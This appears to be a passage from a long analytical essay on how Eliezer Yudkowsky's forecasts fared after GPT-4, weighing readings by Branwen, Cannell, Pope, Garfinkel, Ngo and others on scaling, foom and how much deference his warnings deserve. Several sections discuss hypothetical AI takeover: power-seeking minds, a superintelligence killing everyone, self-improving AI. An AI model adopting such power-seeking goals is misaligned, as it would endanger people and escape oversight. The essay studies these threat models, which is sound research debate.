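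The credit Yudkowsky gave Branwen is easier to check because Branwen published his version of the scaling hypothesis in 2020, whereas we have to take someone's word for what Christiano expected. GPT-3 itself had surprised Branwen, so the credit is mainly for what he wrote about the models that would follow. The comparison with Branwen is also less flattering to Yudkowsky than the one he made in February. Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson, who expected less from a single general system, and worse than Branwen, who expected more from scale.

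### How OpenAI had built it

Yudkowsky was surprised both by what GPT-4 could do and by how OpenAI had made it. He had expected progress to need more new ideas, but he told Fridman that OpenAI had probably taken the same basic design as GPT-3 and used about twenty times as much computing power.

He was guessing, and he told Patel that he didn't know whether stacking layers was all OpenAI had done. If the company had simply made GPT-3 bigger, then he had been wrong about stacking layers, at least up to the level of GPT-4. But if its researchers had found an important new idea and kept it secret, then stacking layers might have stopped bringing improvements, as he had expected, and he would have been wrong only about how soon AI would be this good.

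His remarks to Bankless gave a reason not to credit everything to size. In the question session, he said that the key idea behind ChatGPT was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he credited to Christiano. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. He also guessed that secret government laboratories could not have produced ChatGPT, because it took so much "fine twiddling and tuning" by people who knew how to do it. This sounds a little like Hanson's view that useful tools depend on many small contributions, and not much like the view that a machine's power comes from one or two insights or that anybody could get it just by buying more chips.

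Yudkowsky's surprise about the method was real but conditional, because he didn't know what the method was. He also said his model of intelligence had barely changed, which is easier to believe if he was wrong about which engineering methods would work than if he was wrong about what intelligence is.

Some listeners thought he had conceded too much. They argued that all known intelligent animals evolved to survive and imitate others only when it helps. In their view, a network that OpenAI trains to imitate people should approach human ability and then stop improving, since nothing in its training rewards it for going further.

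Yudkowsky's remarks to Patel contain an answer to this, although they were discussing whether a model trained on human writing would have human motives. He said that such a model has to predict everyone on the internet and switch between them based on a few cues, rather than learn to be an average person. He compared this to predicting every player in a database of chess games, which is very different from being an average player. He said that to predict what somebody will say, the model must be at least as smart as that person, and probably smarter, just as an actor playing a character very unlike himself has to do the character's thinking and some of his own. He admitted that this argument wasn't airtight.

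I think he is right that human ability is not the ceiling for this task. A model that could predict the next line of a brilliant scientist's unfinished paper would have to be able to do some of the science. This removes one reason to expect language models to stop at human level, but it doesn't prove they will reach that level, because a real network may fall short of perfect prediction.

### No clear jump

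Fridman asked whether general intelligence could be measured, and whether Yudkowsky would know it when he saw it. Yudkowsky compared the situation to boiling a frog, because when change is gradual enough, it's always hard to tell where the boundaries are. Some people were saying that GPT-4 showed a spark of general intelligence, and others that it was fifty years away. He thought the second group couldn't possibly know that, even if it turned out to be true.

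Fridman then asked whether there might be a sudden change after which nobody could doubt it. "I was expecting more of that," Yudkowsky answered. He had pictured a series of separate discoveries, including the transformer. People would stack up transformers for a while, and then somebody would make a final discovery and get something that was more clearly a general intelligence. He said GPT-4 was "kind of on the threshold and neither here nor there", and that this was not quite how he had expected things to play out.

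This is the most he said about his earlier picture in any of the three interviews, and it fits what he had said before GPT-3. In 2011 he estimated that about ten insights were missing, and possibly only one or two, so it makes sense that he would wait for a last one and expect to notice when it arrived. But he must have been describing a fairly recent version of the picture, since it already included the transformer.

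Yudkowsky still expected a jump. In the Patel interview he said he suspected that, as the people a model imitates get smarter, "a new coherence" would eventually emerge inside it, with strange results. In February he had told Bankless that the catastrophe would probably begin when an AI crossed a critical threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI. After GPT-4 he seems to have still believed in some kind of threshold, but no longer expected it to come when a system first looks generally intelligent.

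That belief is reasonable, but it makes his view harder to test. If a system can be close to general intelligence without any visible jump, people need some other way to tell when to expect the jump, and he didn't offer one in March.

### A long time near human level

He told Patel that he had expected AI to spend less time near human level. This surprise is separate from the lack of a clear jump, because an AI could jump suddenly into the human range and then stay there for ten years, or move gradually through the whole range in a month.

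In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky explained why he expected AI to stay at human level only briefly. Adams had asked why the disaster would come too quickly for anyone to see it, and Yudkowsky used Go as an example. He said that programs could at first compete with professionals, and a year later they were beating the world champion. Another year after that came AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to train. He partly remembered Branwen saying that the program had been equal to a human player for about thirty minutes, on a particular floor of a DeepMind building.

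He pointed out that none of these programs could improve its own design, so a system that could might be even faster. If the first such system wasn't fast, somebody would build another that was. He even said that a superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AIs had killed a million people, which makes a long middle period unlikely.

The change he reported to Patel followed a similar one in 2021, when he told Ngo that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein was a little wider than he used to think, because AI had taken a couple of years to cross the human range at Go. But it was never obvious that crossing that range would mean the same thing for language models as for Go. Go is one narrow game with a clear winner, while a language model can be better than most people at recalling facts and worse than a child at keeping track of brackets.

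How long AI had been near human level also depends on when it got there. If an AI is near human level once it matches people at some tasks while failing at others, GPT-3 qualifies, and the field had been there for almost three years by the time of the Patel interview. Yudkowsky had refused to count GPT-3 in 2021, when he ranked it below a person at the 10th percentile. By that standard, language models might have entered the human range only with ChatGPT or GPT-4, months or weeks before the interview. If he still held that low opinion of GPT-3, he couldn't easily say that AI had already stayed near human level for a surprisingly long time, unless he had expected it to stay there very briefly.

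### Updating ahead of the next model

Yudkowsky told Fridman that he was "trying not to be wrong in the same way that I've been wrong before", so he suggested that GPT-5 might be a more obvious case of general intelligence. He had been too slow to believe in neural networks, and then in bigger transformers. If he only changed his mind after each release, he could expect the next one to surprise him too.

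There is a simple rule of probability behind this. If you can tell which way the next piece of evidence will push you, you should already have moved. Suppose that somebody gives a 10% chance that the next model but one will be a general intelligence. They are 80% sure that the next model will impress them, in which case they'll go up to 30%, and otherwise they'll drop to 5%. The average of where they expect to end up is

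0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

So 10% was too low. They should say 25% now, and save themselves most of the surprise.

Yudkowsky told Patel, without giving numbers like these, that he was no longer willing to say GPT-6 would not end the world. He put more than half of his probability on GPT-5 not ending it, which implies a risk that most people would find shocking, though he didn't say how large. "I don't actually know what GPT-5 is going to be like," he said, adding that it had been very hard to predict how fast these systems gained abilities as companies trained bigger ones.

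In February, he had doubted that language models would end the world but allowed that GPT-7 might. He now wouldn't rule out GPT-6 doing so, which is a change of only one model. The bigger change is that he had given up his view of where the technology was going without forming a definite new one. His uncertainty about OpenAI's methods doesn't affect this much, since GPT-6 would be whatever OpenAI chose to build and call GPT-6.

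This was a good response to having just been wrong, and it's to his credit that he did it in front of a large audience. But someone who says he doesn't know what the next model will do is also very hard to prove wrong a second time. A list of things that GPT-5 would or wouldn't be able to do would be a better test of his theory.

Yudkowsky thought his failure to predict GPT-4 was bad news for alignment, and he also treated it as a reason to halt AI sooner. Patel asked whether it would be better to wait until GPT-6, when the danger might be plainer, than to call for a halt now and seem to cry wolf. Yudkowsky agreed that existing systems weren't dangerous and said nobody was claiming they were. But if he couldn't tell what GPT-5 would be like, he couldn't tell how much room would be left after it. By then, he argued, businesses might have built GPT-4's successors into everything, which would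 make a halt harder. And since training methods keep getting more efficient, a limit on computing power would only slow progress, so it would be better to start from a weaker system.

### Surprise at support for a halt

People also surprised him that spring. In February he told Bankless that anyone who hoped for a political solution had "frankly not understood the technical problem", and asked how the world could possibly get from where it was to a ban that covered even North Korea. By the end of March he had called in *Time* for a moratorium on further large training runs.

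Patel asked what the point of the article was, given that governments probably wouldn't agree to such a thing. Yudkowsky said he had thought so too, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to the idea. "I assumed that this concept had no popular support," he said. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." He said it seemed foolish not even to try to say what should be done.

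He had changed his mind about whether people would listen, but apparently not about whether they would succeed. In the same answer about what a sane planet would do, he said he thought we were all going to die. His evidence was also weak. He described it as reports and rumours, and when Patel asked whether anyone in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they understood the problem, he said no.

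This admission has no bearing on whether he understood AI, though it's easy to confuse with the others because he made it in the same interview and it's about the same few weeks. Somebody could predict exactly how language models would develop and still misjudge what voters would think of them.

### The rest of the year, and the rest of MIRI

In July Yudkowsky joined a roundtable with Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posted the transcript on his blog. The host, Coleman Hughes, said that ChatGPT seemed pretty nice and asked why AI was going to destroy us. Yudkowsky began by saying that we don't understand the things we build. That point was safer than a forecast because it holds whether a model does better or worse than he expected.

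Neither Soares nor Bensinger seems to have said publicly in 2023 that GPT-4 had exceeded his expectations. That autumn, both took part in a debate about whether MIRI had misjudged how well AI would understand human values, but the debate was mostly about what MIRI had meant in its older writing. In the Bankless question session, Adams read out a line he thought came from MIRI's executive director, who was then Soares: "We've given up hope, but not the fight." If Soares did say it, it reflects his pessimism about alignment but doesn't show what he had expected from language models.

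Speaking for MIRI as a whole, Yudkowsky told Bankless in February that it had mostly pursued lines of research that "haven't really panned out". He considered this respectable, because nobody had known in advance that they would fail. He was on a sort of sabbatical, and said that when it ended he might go to Anthropic, Redwood Research or another small organisation to see if he could think of anything clever to do with "giant inscrutable matrices", his name for neural networks. So before GPT-4 came out he was already considering work on a kind of AI he had never wanted anyone to build. That was his own plan, though, and his admissions in March don't show what everyone else at MIRI thought. His colleagues may have been just as surprised, or they may have expected GPT-4 and not said so.

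## The reading that the surprise concerned only the method

Yudkowsky thought he had misjudged how people would build capable AI, but not what a very capable AI would be like. When Patel asked how his model of intelligence had changed after GPT-4, he answered, "Very little." He compared the news to seeing the Wright brothers' first aeroplane get off the ground, which teaches an observer what fixed wings can do but nothing new about what flight is. Many people who share his worries about AI read his admissions the same way.

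### What the theory is about

The theory he wants to protect is quite abstract. Patel asked whether a full explanation of intelligence might one day show that the whole framework was wrong. Yudkowsky said no, and sketched it. A mind prefers some outcomes to others. It learns how the world turns actions into outcomes, and then works backwards from the outcomes it likes to the actions that lead there. Since it can rarely be certain what an action will do, it also needs to know how much it wants each outcome, so that it can weigh them by their probabilities. The standard way to write this down is that the mind picks the action *a* with the highest value of

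Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is how much the mind wants it.

The formula applies equally to a hand-written program and to a network trained on the internet. Yudkowsky argues that the danger arises because a mind that wants almost anything will get more of it if it has more power. He told Patel that this is a fact about the environment, not a quirk of a particular kind of mind. He also thinks that very few goals are best served by keeping people around. He said that even an AI that only wanted to predict text would do best in a universe with very predictable text and no humans.

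On this reading, GPT-4 is evidence only about how engineers might build such a mind. Yudkowsky didn't think GPT-4 was smart enough to scheme against anyone, so he wouldn't expect its good behaviour to show what a much smarter system would do.

Patel looked for evidence in clever people instead. He pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer was brilliant and ran the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb without secretly using it for his own purposes. Yudkowsky replied that Oppenheimer had preferences but lacked the options to act on them. He asked whether Oppenheimer, if offered a genie and dominion over the galaxy, would really have let poverty and disease continue. If Yudkowsky is right, we can't learn much about how a mind will use great power by watching it while it has little.

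He also said that it's easier to predict the endpoint than the path. Looking back at why he hadn't expected AI to linger near human level, he said that AI was always going to gain its abilities in some order, but that he had found it much easier to picture a system with all of them than one with only some, which he called a bias. Somebody can be right about the endpoint and still be wrong about the path. In 2010, for example, anyone could have said that a superhuman Go program would beat the best professionals, without knowing how or when people would build it.

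But Patel pointed out that it would be weird if a model on which the world ends and a model on which it doesn't made the same predictions until the end. Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano had tried hard to find a nearer disagreement. The best they came up with was the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky put at 16% and Christiano at 8%. AI systems reached it in the summer of 2025. That result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, but it concerns the speed of progress and doesn't help us decide what a superintelligence would want.

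### Further along the line

Defenders of this reading often add that Yudkowsky was wrong in the same direction as his old opponent Hanson, but by less. The idea comes from *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a post about DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky imagined a line with Hanson's position on one side and his own on the other, and wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

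AlphaGo Zero was simpler than the earlier AlphaGo, which used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero did both with a single network that had no hand-designed Go features.

As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought that an AI's need for accumulated human knowledge, and for specialised components from many companies, would slow it down. But a single laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human games. Yudkowsky recalled saying that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought events had confirmed this. He was also struck by how quickly Go programs had surpassed professional players without redesigning themselves. His 2008 case for foom was mostly about self-improvement, so it hadn't required progress this fast without it.

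Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world where a program can generate all the experience it needs. Hanson could still argue that the real world is full of facts that are hard to learn no matter how fast one thinks. If Hanson did, Yudkowsky wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for signs that it was false.

Hanson gave the result very little weight. He counted AlphaGo Zero as one more simple tool, like those that programmers use to sort lists, and he thought broad ability comes from very complicated combinations of tools. He said the actual complexity of systems that are both strong and broad would be better evidence. One reader who leaned towards Hanson suggested a similar test, which was whether a long run of AI systems would get more capable without getting more complicated.

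GPT-3 meets that test much better than AlphaGo Zero did, because it could do a wide range of tasks with nearly the same design as GPT-2. If OpenAI built GPT-4 mostly by making GPT-3 bigger, GPT-4 meets it even better. So people who apply Yudkowsky's line to language models have a stronger case than he had in 2017. By September 2021 he had applied it more widely, saying in a group chat that it was "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise.

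Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of this account to Patel. Hanson had expected handcrafted systems, each full of human knowledge about its own domain, while Yudkowsky had expected a carefully crafted architecture with subsystems that would learn about each domain from data. In the end, people didn't need even that architecture. Yudkowsky said Branwen had won the foom debate, with a position much further from Hanson's than Yudkowsky's own.

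This is right if the line measures how much structure people have to design by hand. It's much less convincing if the line concerns where an AI's knowledge comes from, since GPT-4, unlike AlphaGo Zero, learned from human writing. One LessWrong commenter called the comparison misleading, arguing that deep learning lay mostly off the line and contradicted both men in different ways. That seems a fairer judgement of the whole debate, though Yudkowsky was still closer to the truth about design.

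### Branwen's reading

Branwen, who Yudkowsky had said was more right, defended him on a narrower point. A LessWrong poster had claimed that Yudkowsky thought neural networks wouldn't work and had explicitly told Fridman so. Branwen asked for the quotation, writing, "Which 'neural nets wouldn't work', exactly?"

Branwen pointed out that researchers have pursued neural networks in several waves over about 75 years, and that deep learning is the latest. He read Yudkowsky as doubting that this wave would go from early successes like AlphaGo all the way to general intelligence. He had always understood Yudkowsky to believe that neural networks could work someday, and that this would be bad because they would be unsafe. Branwen agreed that they would be unsafe, and he still thinks so.

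The post's author added the quotation, in which Yudkowsky talks about stacking transformer layers and not about neural networks in general. The author kept the claim, though, because Yudkowsky himself had called it a wrong prediction. Branwen seems to be right about that passage, but this doesn't entirely settle the matter, because elsewhere in the interview Yudkowsky also admitted, in much broader terms, that he had been too pessimistic about neural networks.

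Branwen also explained in the exchange why he had done better. Jacob Cannell, a long-standing advocate of brain-like networks, blamed groupthink at MIRI and on LessWrong. Branwen didn't think he was especially immune to groupthink. He said he had been "paying much closer attention to the DL [deep learning] literature" and cataloguing examples of networks that improved with size.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* contains much of that catalogue. In one example, a program that practised on a few hundred levels of a video game learned each one separately and got worse at the others, but with thousands of levels it began to cope with levels it had never seen. Image generators also became more stable when researchers trained them on much larger collections of pictures. Branwen's theory was that this happens because a network can memorise only a limited number of sums, and the internet contains far more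 than that, so eventually the simplest way to predict them is to learn arithmetic. But someone who read enough papers could notice the pattern without that theory. Patel introduced Branwen in an interview as one of the first people to see the scaling of language models coming.

If this explanation is correct, Yudkowsky's mistake came mainly from not following one branch of research closely enough, and that wouldn't show that his theory of intelligence was bad. This defence is a little awkward, since he had been warning the world about AI for most of that time and people might reasonably have expected him to keep up.

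Branwen's agreement about the danger also supports this reading. Yudkowsky told Patel that anyone who searched the whole planet could find people who had made better predictions than his, and he named Branwen and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He then asked, "Are these people currently telling you that you're safe? No, they are not." So expecting more from scale doesn't by itself make people relaxed about AI. But Yudkowsky chose those two examples himself, and Christiano, who said that GPT-3 was close to what he had expected, was far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

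### How other sympathetic readers took it

Bensinger had already defended a similar distinction in 2022, when he and Soares argued that self-improvement was never central to the case for danger. Another defender on LessWrong broke the foom argument into several claims, none of which required AI to be unimpressive beforehand. According to this defender, Yudkowsky had argued that human brains aren't hard to improve on, that fairly simple algorithms can do it, and that a general intelligence is more than a bundle of separate skills. He had also argued that the parts of a mind work better inside one brain than scattered across an economy. AlphaGo could support these claims even though no foom had happened.

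After GPT-4, a commenter who mostly sided with MIRI said the surprise was how much a system clearly below human level could do. It could write fluently, recall facts and reason a little. But MIRI had consistently said that the hard problems begin at human level, so a system below that level couldn't reveal much about them. The commenter made a "massive update" towards capabilities being easy to get, and only a small one towards parts of alignment being easier. They allowed that people at MIRI might be updating too little.

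The surprises led at least some readers to trust Yudkowsky more. One remembered taking AlphaGo as a sign that he was more correct than Hanson about foom, and changing their views a lot because of it. That trust depends on the comparison with Hanson. Yudkowsky's candour is a different reason to trust him. It's probably a good reason to believe his account of what he used to think, but it's a weaker reason to believe his next forecast.

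### Whether method and danger were independent

This reading assumes that Yudkowsky could be wrong about how people would build AI without that affecting his claims about the danger. Some of his own remarks are hard to reconcile with this assumption.

About eighteen minutes after telling Patel that his model of intelligence had changed very little, he said he had expected AI to contain multiple specialised systems, something like the brain's visual cortex. It turned out that people could just stack more layers. "That's an update," he said. "It makes everything a lot more grim." He explained that as programs get simpler, what they learn gets more opaque. He thought that far more powerful versions of the AI of 2001 would have been enormously better for alignment, because people could see why those programs did what they did.

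So the method matters a lot to how dangerous he thinks AI is. He may still have been wrong only about the method, but learning that he was wrong also made him think AI is more dangerous.

It also affected his view of speed. In the 2021 chat he said that since systems were scaling so well without self-improvement, it was more plausible that AI would stay at interesting levels short of superintelligence for a while before any foom. A commenter close to MIRI had made this connection in 2017, in the discussion of Hanson's reply, saying that the main reason to expect a slower takeoff would be that the first general AIs needed extremely large amounts of computing power. The MIRI people this commenter had talked to doubted this, because they thought the world already had more than enough hardware. GPT-4 doesn't disprove their view, but it certainly wasn't cheap to train. The commenter didn't find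 the need for so much computing power reassuring, though, because an expensive mess that nobody understood would be very hard to align.

Patel asked whether a sudden takeoff is less likely if a language model needs another billion-dollar training run to improve itself. Yudkowsky answered that at some point AIs will be better than people at building AI systems, and that foom will definitely have started by then. Patel later suggested that such an expensive step would at least be easier to detect. Yudkowsky said he was pretty sure that "the things that are smart enough no longer need the giant runs." This is a belief about methods. He thinks there is a much cheaper way to build a mind than the one people found, and that a clever enough AI will discover it. He may be right, since an efficient method could exist even though people got somewhere with a wasteful one. But his forecast of a fast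 takeoff then depends on a judgement about engineering, which is where he admits he went wrong.

The step from language models to the formula at the start of this section also depends on the method. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Yudkowsky expects that such a system, if it gets smart enough, will end up pursuing outcomes of its own. He told Patel that his arguments for this weren't airtight. Somebody could accept everything he believes about minds that pursue outcomes and still doubt that this kind of training produces one.

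Two beliefs can also stand or fall together when neither implies the other, if they come from the same source. Suppose we think there is a 60% chance that somebody's intuitions about AI are good. If they are good, there is an 80% chance that language models will stall and a 90% chance that AI is very dangerous. If they are poor, the chances are 40% and 50%. We start out at

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

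for danger. Then language models don't stall. The chance that the intuitions are good falls from 60% to a third, and the chance of danger falls to about 63%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a failed prediction about method can reduce our confidence in a warning without refuting any step of the argument for it.

Someone who accepts the comparison with Hanson could raise the 60% again, because Yudkowsky's intuitions about engineering did better than Hanson's. It also matters how much each part of the warning depended on those intuitions. The claim that power is useful for almost any goal hardly depends on them, and many people who never had an opinion about transformers accept it. Yudkowsky's confidence in a fast takeoff depends on them heavily, so the Wright Flyer comparison does much less to defend it.

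## The reading that the surprise counts against the theory

Jacob Cannell thinks that Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks and his pessimism about AI came from the same view of the mind. In the LessWrong exchange where he complained of groupthink, Cannell said that much of the community's thinking on AI safety rested on a set of correlated, mistaken beliefs about neural networks, which undermined many of its conclusions. He said the defence that MIRI had only thought other kinds of AI would be safer doesn't help much if no other kind ever had a chance of working.

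### Cannell's four beliefs

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell lists four beliefs that he thinks the case for doom depends on:

- The brain is inefficient hardware. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that its computation was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, the least energy that physics allows at that temperature.
- The mind is inefficient software. Cannell traces this to the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who described the mind as a collection of special-purpose mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems.
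- There is enormous room to improve on both, partly through nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom.
- Possible minds vary so widely that an AI would almost certainly be nothing like a person.

Together they explain how a foom could end in extinction. Because a human-level mind is so inefficient, an AI could become many times more capable on the computers it already has. It could then invent nanotechnology, and since its mind is alien, it would have no reason to spare anyone. Cannell argues that without that inefficiency there is little room for sudden self-improvement, and that if AI minds aren't alien, doom isn't the default outcome.

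Cannell holds a version of the scaling hypothesis. In his view, evolution found the general learning method behind intelligence more than once, and AI researchers had largely worked it out by the 1990s. He thinks the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain with about ten times the training, mostly because it is three times as big and our childhoods are three times as long. He estimates that thirty years of human learning take between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, and that networks with that much training already have much of human intelligence. He also expected language models to think in humanlike ways, because training a network on what people write partly copies their minds. He points out that, like people, the models are bad at multiplying large numbers and respond to flattery.

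GPT-4 is clearly relevant to the belief about software. Yudkowsky's old expectation that AI would contain several specialised systems fits Cannell's account of where his doubts came from. But someone could be wrong about transformers and still be right about how much energy a neuron wastes. Cannell's argument about neurons rests on physics, and another LessWrong writer disputed it within hours. Cannell later accepted that he should make the weaker claim that the brain is near the limits for conventional computation.

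Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the argument for doom doesn't need these beliefs. Even if brains are efficient, he said, a superintelligence could just build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell replied that a typical power plant could run about a million AI chips, perhaps 50 to 100 times as many as he guessed OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. In 2023, he said, those chips would have cost over $100 billion, and Nvidia would have had to make about ten times as many chips as it did. Habryka answered that the bottleneck was then chip production, not energy, and that hardware would probably improve enormously over the next few decades.

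Cannell said he was attacking only Yudkowsky's particular story of a foom on ordinary hardware. He himself expects AIs to become much smarter than people, mainly because they will run faster and use more power. He thinks that if AI causes extinction, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting us in the economy. So his argument counts much more against a fast takeoff than against danger in general. One commenter, who had pressed him hard, eventually agreed that anyone who predicts a sudden gain of more than a hundredfold on an AI's training hardware should answer Cannell first.

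### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, replied to the Bankless interview in March 2023. GPT-4 was out by then, but Yudkowsky had not yet spoken to Fridman, so Pope had no admissions to cite. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) goes through the interview claim by claim, and several of the objections are about forecasts.

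Pope was "a lot more bullish" about current methods than Yudkowsky had been on Bankless. He said researchers had already tried many cleverer-sounding ideas, such as networks that edit their own parameters and programs that search for better training algorithms, but most didn't work very well. In his view, the usual approach was ahead because it gave better results than anything else people had tried. When a new idea did help, it usually fitted in with existing methods, including those for alignment.

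Pope also thought that powerful thinking mostly comes from simple learning processes applied to complicated data. Google's researchers designed the transformer for language, but with hardly any changes it can learn to recognise images, play games and process audio. Pope described progress since GPT-3 as "fast, but smooth", and did not expect AIs to jump from being better than people at some tasks to being better at everything. He noted that GPT-4 beat most people on many hard exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence.

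Nine days after Pope published this, Yudkowsky told Fridman that he had expected a clearer jump. On that point, events had gone more as Pope described. Pope's more important claim is that each new advance will leave alignment methods roughly as useful as before. That claim concerns systems more capable than GPT-4, so GPT-4 could not settle it.

### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2008

Pope also linked to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, describing it as an explanation of why Yudkowsky didn't expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks. He added in brackets that, more precisely, Yudkowsky was dismissing an analogy with the brain.

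The essay is about reasoning by analogy. Yudkowsky says that two things that share one property need not share any other. He imagines someone who builds a network that is parallel, interconnected and complicated, like the brain, and announces, "Behold, now intelligence shall emerge from this neural network as well!" Yudkowsky continues, "And nothing happens," and then asks why intelligence should emerge.

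A commenter who disagreed with Pope said this means that a design which shares one feature with the brain may not share its intelligence, not that nobody can make an AI out of neural networks. The commenter thought the essay had held up well, because how researchers organise a network matters a great deal, and someone who planned only to make it wider would have failed.

Another commenter cited a second essay from the same year, in which Yudkowsky answers somebody who marvels that neural networks solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky says that if you don't know how your AI works, "that is not good. It is bad." He doesn't deny that the networks solve problems, and the commenter took his objection as a point about safety.

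But one passage in the second essay is harder to defend. Yudkowsky writes that it's hard to build a flying machine if all you understand about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need a concept of lift. This claim is about whether the machine will work at all. One critic replied that the Montgolfier brothers could see fabric float above a fire, and could build and test balloons without a full theory of flight. A defender answered that modern networks are built mostly by training, which takes a vast amount of data and computing power because nobody understands intelligence well enough to build them more directly.

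Pope's critics seem to be right about the first passage. It contains no forecast, and its advice is good, since resembling a brain is a poor reason to expect a network to be intelligent. "And nothing happens" does suggest that Yudkowsky didn't expect much, though it also fairly described most attempts up to 2008. The passage about flight is better evidence of a mistake, because he treated theory as necessary for engineers to get far, and they got very far without it. He did say "hard", which is weaker than "impossible", and GPT-4 was hard to build.

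The critic who pressed this most also cared about the old essays because of a recent discussion between Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. In it, Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that people could give an AI human morality by copying how evolution gave it to us. He said nothing remotely like current training methods would do it, however large the network. The critic thought this sounded much like Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, and that in both cases he had confidently ruled out a result without explaining in detail what would prevent it. The critic later admitted to presenting an interpretation of the 2008 essay as if it were what Yudkowsky had said, and edited the comment. The comparison is still worth making because it concerns how Yudkowsky reasons about alignment as well as which engineering methods he favoured, but two short passages are limited evidence of a habit.

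Yudkowsky replied briefly to Pope, saying the post was "kinda long" and asking for its strongest point. He was surprised that anyone would choose to answer an unscripted podcast for a general audience, and suggested picking an item from his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. Pope chose one about evolution. The exchange did not address whether Yudkowsky had misjudged neural networks, though he told Fridman soon afterwards that he had.

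### How much a miss should count

Most people who worry about AI haven't worked through the arguments themselves, and rely partly on the judgment of those who have. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought they were relying too much on Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

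He gave six examples, which he called cherry-picked. Two were fairly clear misses. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity, and in 2001 he wrote that his own small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Three others were more debatable: Yudkowsky's confidence in 2008 that a small team with little computing power could set off a sudden takeoff, his treatment of early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, and his reliance on theorems about rational choice. The sixth was that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken this record into account.

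One commenter objected to almost all of Garfinkel's argument. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote the nanotechnology essay, that he had called the 2001 date "only a guess", and that he tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The commenter also argued that Garfinkel could hardly blame Yudkowsky for not admitting that the three disputed claims were wrong, since he still believed them. Garfinkel replied that old forecasts are the ones we can check, and that the nanotechnology scare was strikingly similar to the present one. Another commenter added that a bad prediction stays on a person's record even if they disown it.

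Yudkowsky had written about his teenage forecasts in an essay built around imaginary conversations. He disliked people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better. He also praised his younger self for being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", whereas a more cautious person might have given a range of dates too wide to prove wrong.

Richard Ngo thought that Garfinkel was using the wrong measure. People who break new ground will make mistakes, he said, while people who never make large claims have no record to criticise. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but preferred to correct for that and then still give his ideas a lot of weight. He illustrated this with an organisation whose value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's claims are right. Say that Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them, and Ngo and everyone else 10%. We could halve Yudkowsky's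 figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight, and get

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

That is only about twice what we would believe if we ignored him, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes a decision about where to donate in a field this uncertain.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at about 99.99%. At that probability, preventing a deadly pandemic could save humanity's future in only one case in 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the others. At a probability below 50%, the risk from AI would reduce the value of the same work by less than half. Ngo answered that we should work out what we should do under each worldview and divide our effort between them, rather than take individual numbers from Yudkowsky. He would give Yudkowsky's worldview perhaps 15 or 20%. Shah replied that the shares still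 matter, since cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% redirects a fifth of the total effort.

Garfinkel's reply to Ngo seems right to me. Yudkowsky may be an unusually original thinker without being unusually good at estimating the probability of disaster, and someone deciding what to work on may need to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%. In a later comment under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's misses against Yudkowsky's long experience, and called his own central claim "importantly under-supported". He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

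All this was before ChatGPT. GPT-4 would be an odd addition to Garfinkel's list, because his clearest examples are of Yudkowsky expecting too much too soon, and Yudkowsky expected too little of GPT-4. That mistake doesn't suggest that he favors dramatic predictions. It does fit another of Garfinkel's complaints, that Yudkowsky had held very confident views about the path to general intelligence that turned out wrong. By admitting the mistake to Fridman's audience, Yudkowsky partly answered the complaint that he doesn't acknowledge his mistakes.

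How much the wrong prediction should count against him depends on how confident he was. If he thought it 60% likely that stacked layers would stall before reaching GPT-4's level, he gave a 40% chance to what happened. Compared with somebody who gave it 50%, the result favours that person's view over his by only five to four. If he was 95% sure, it favours their view by ten to one. He has told interviewers what he used to say, but not how confident he was.

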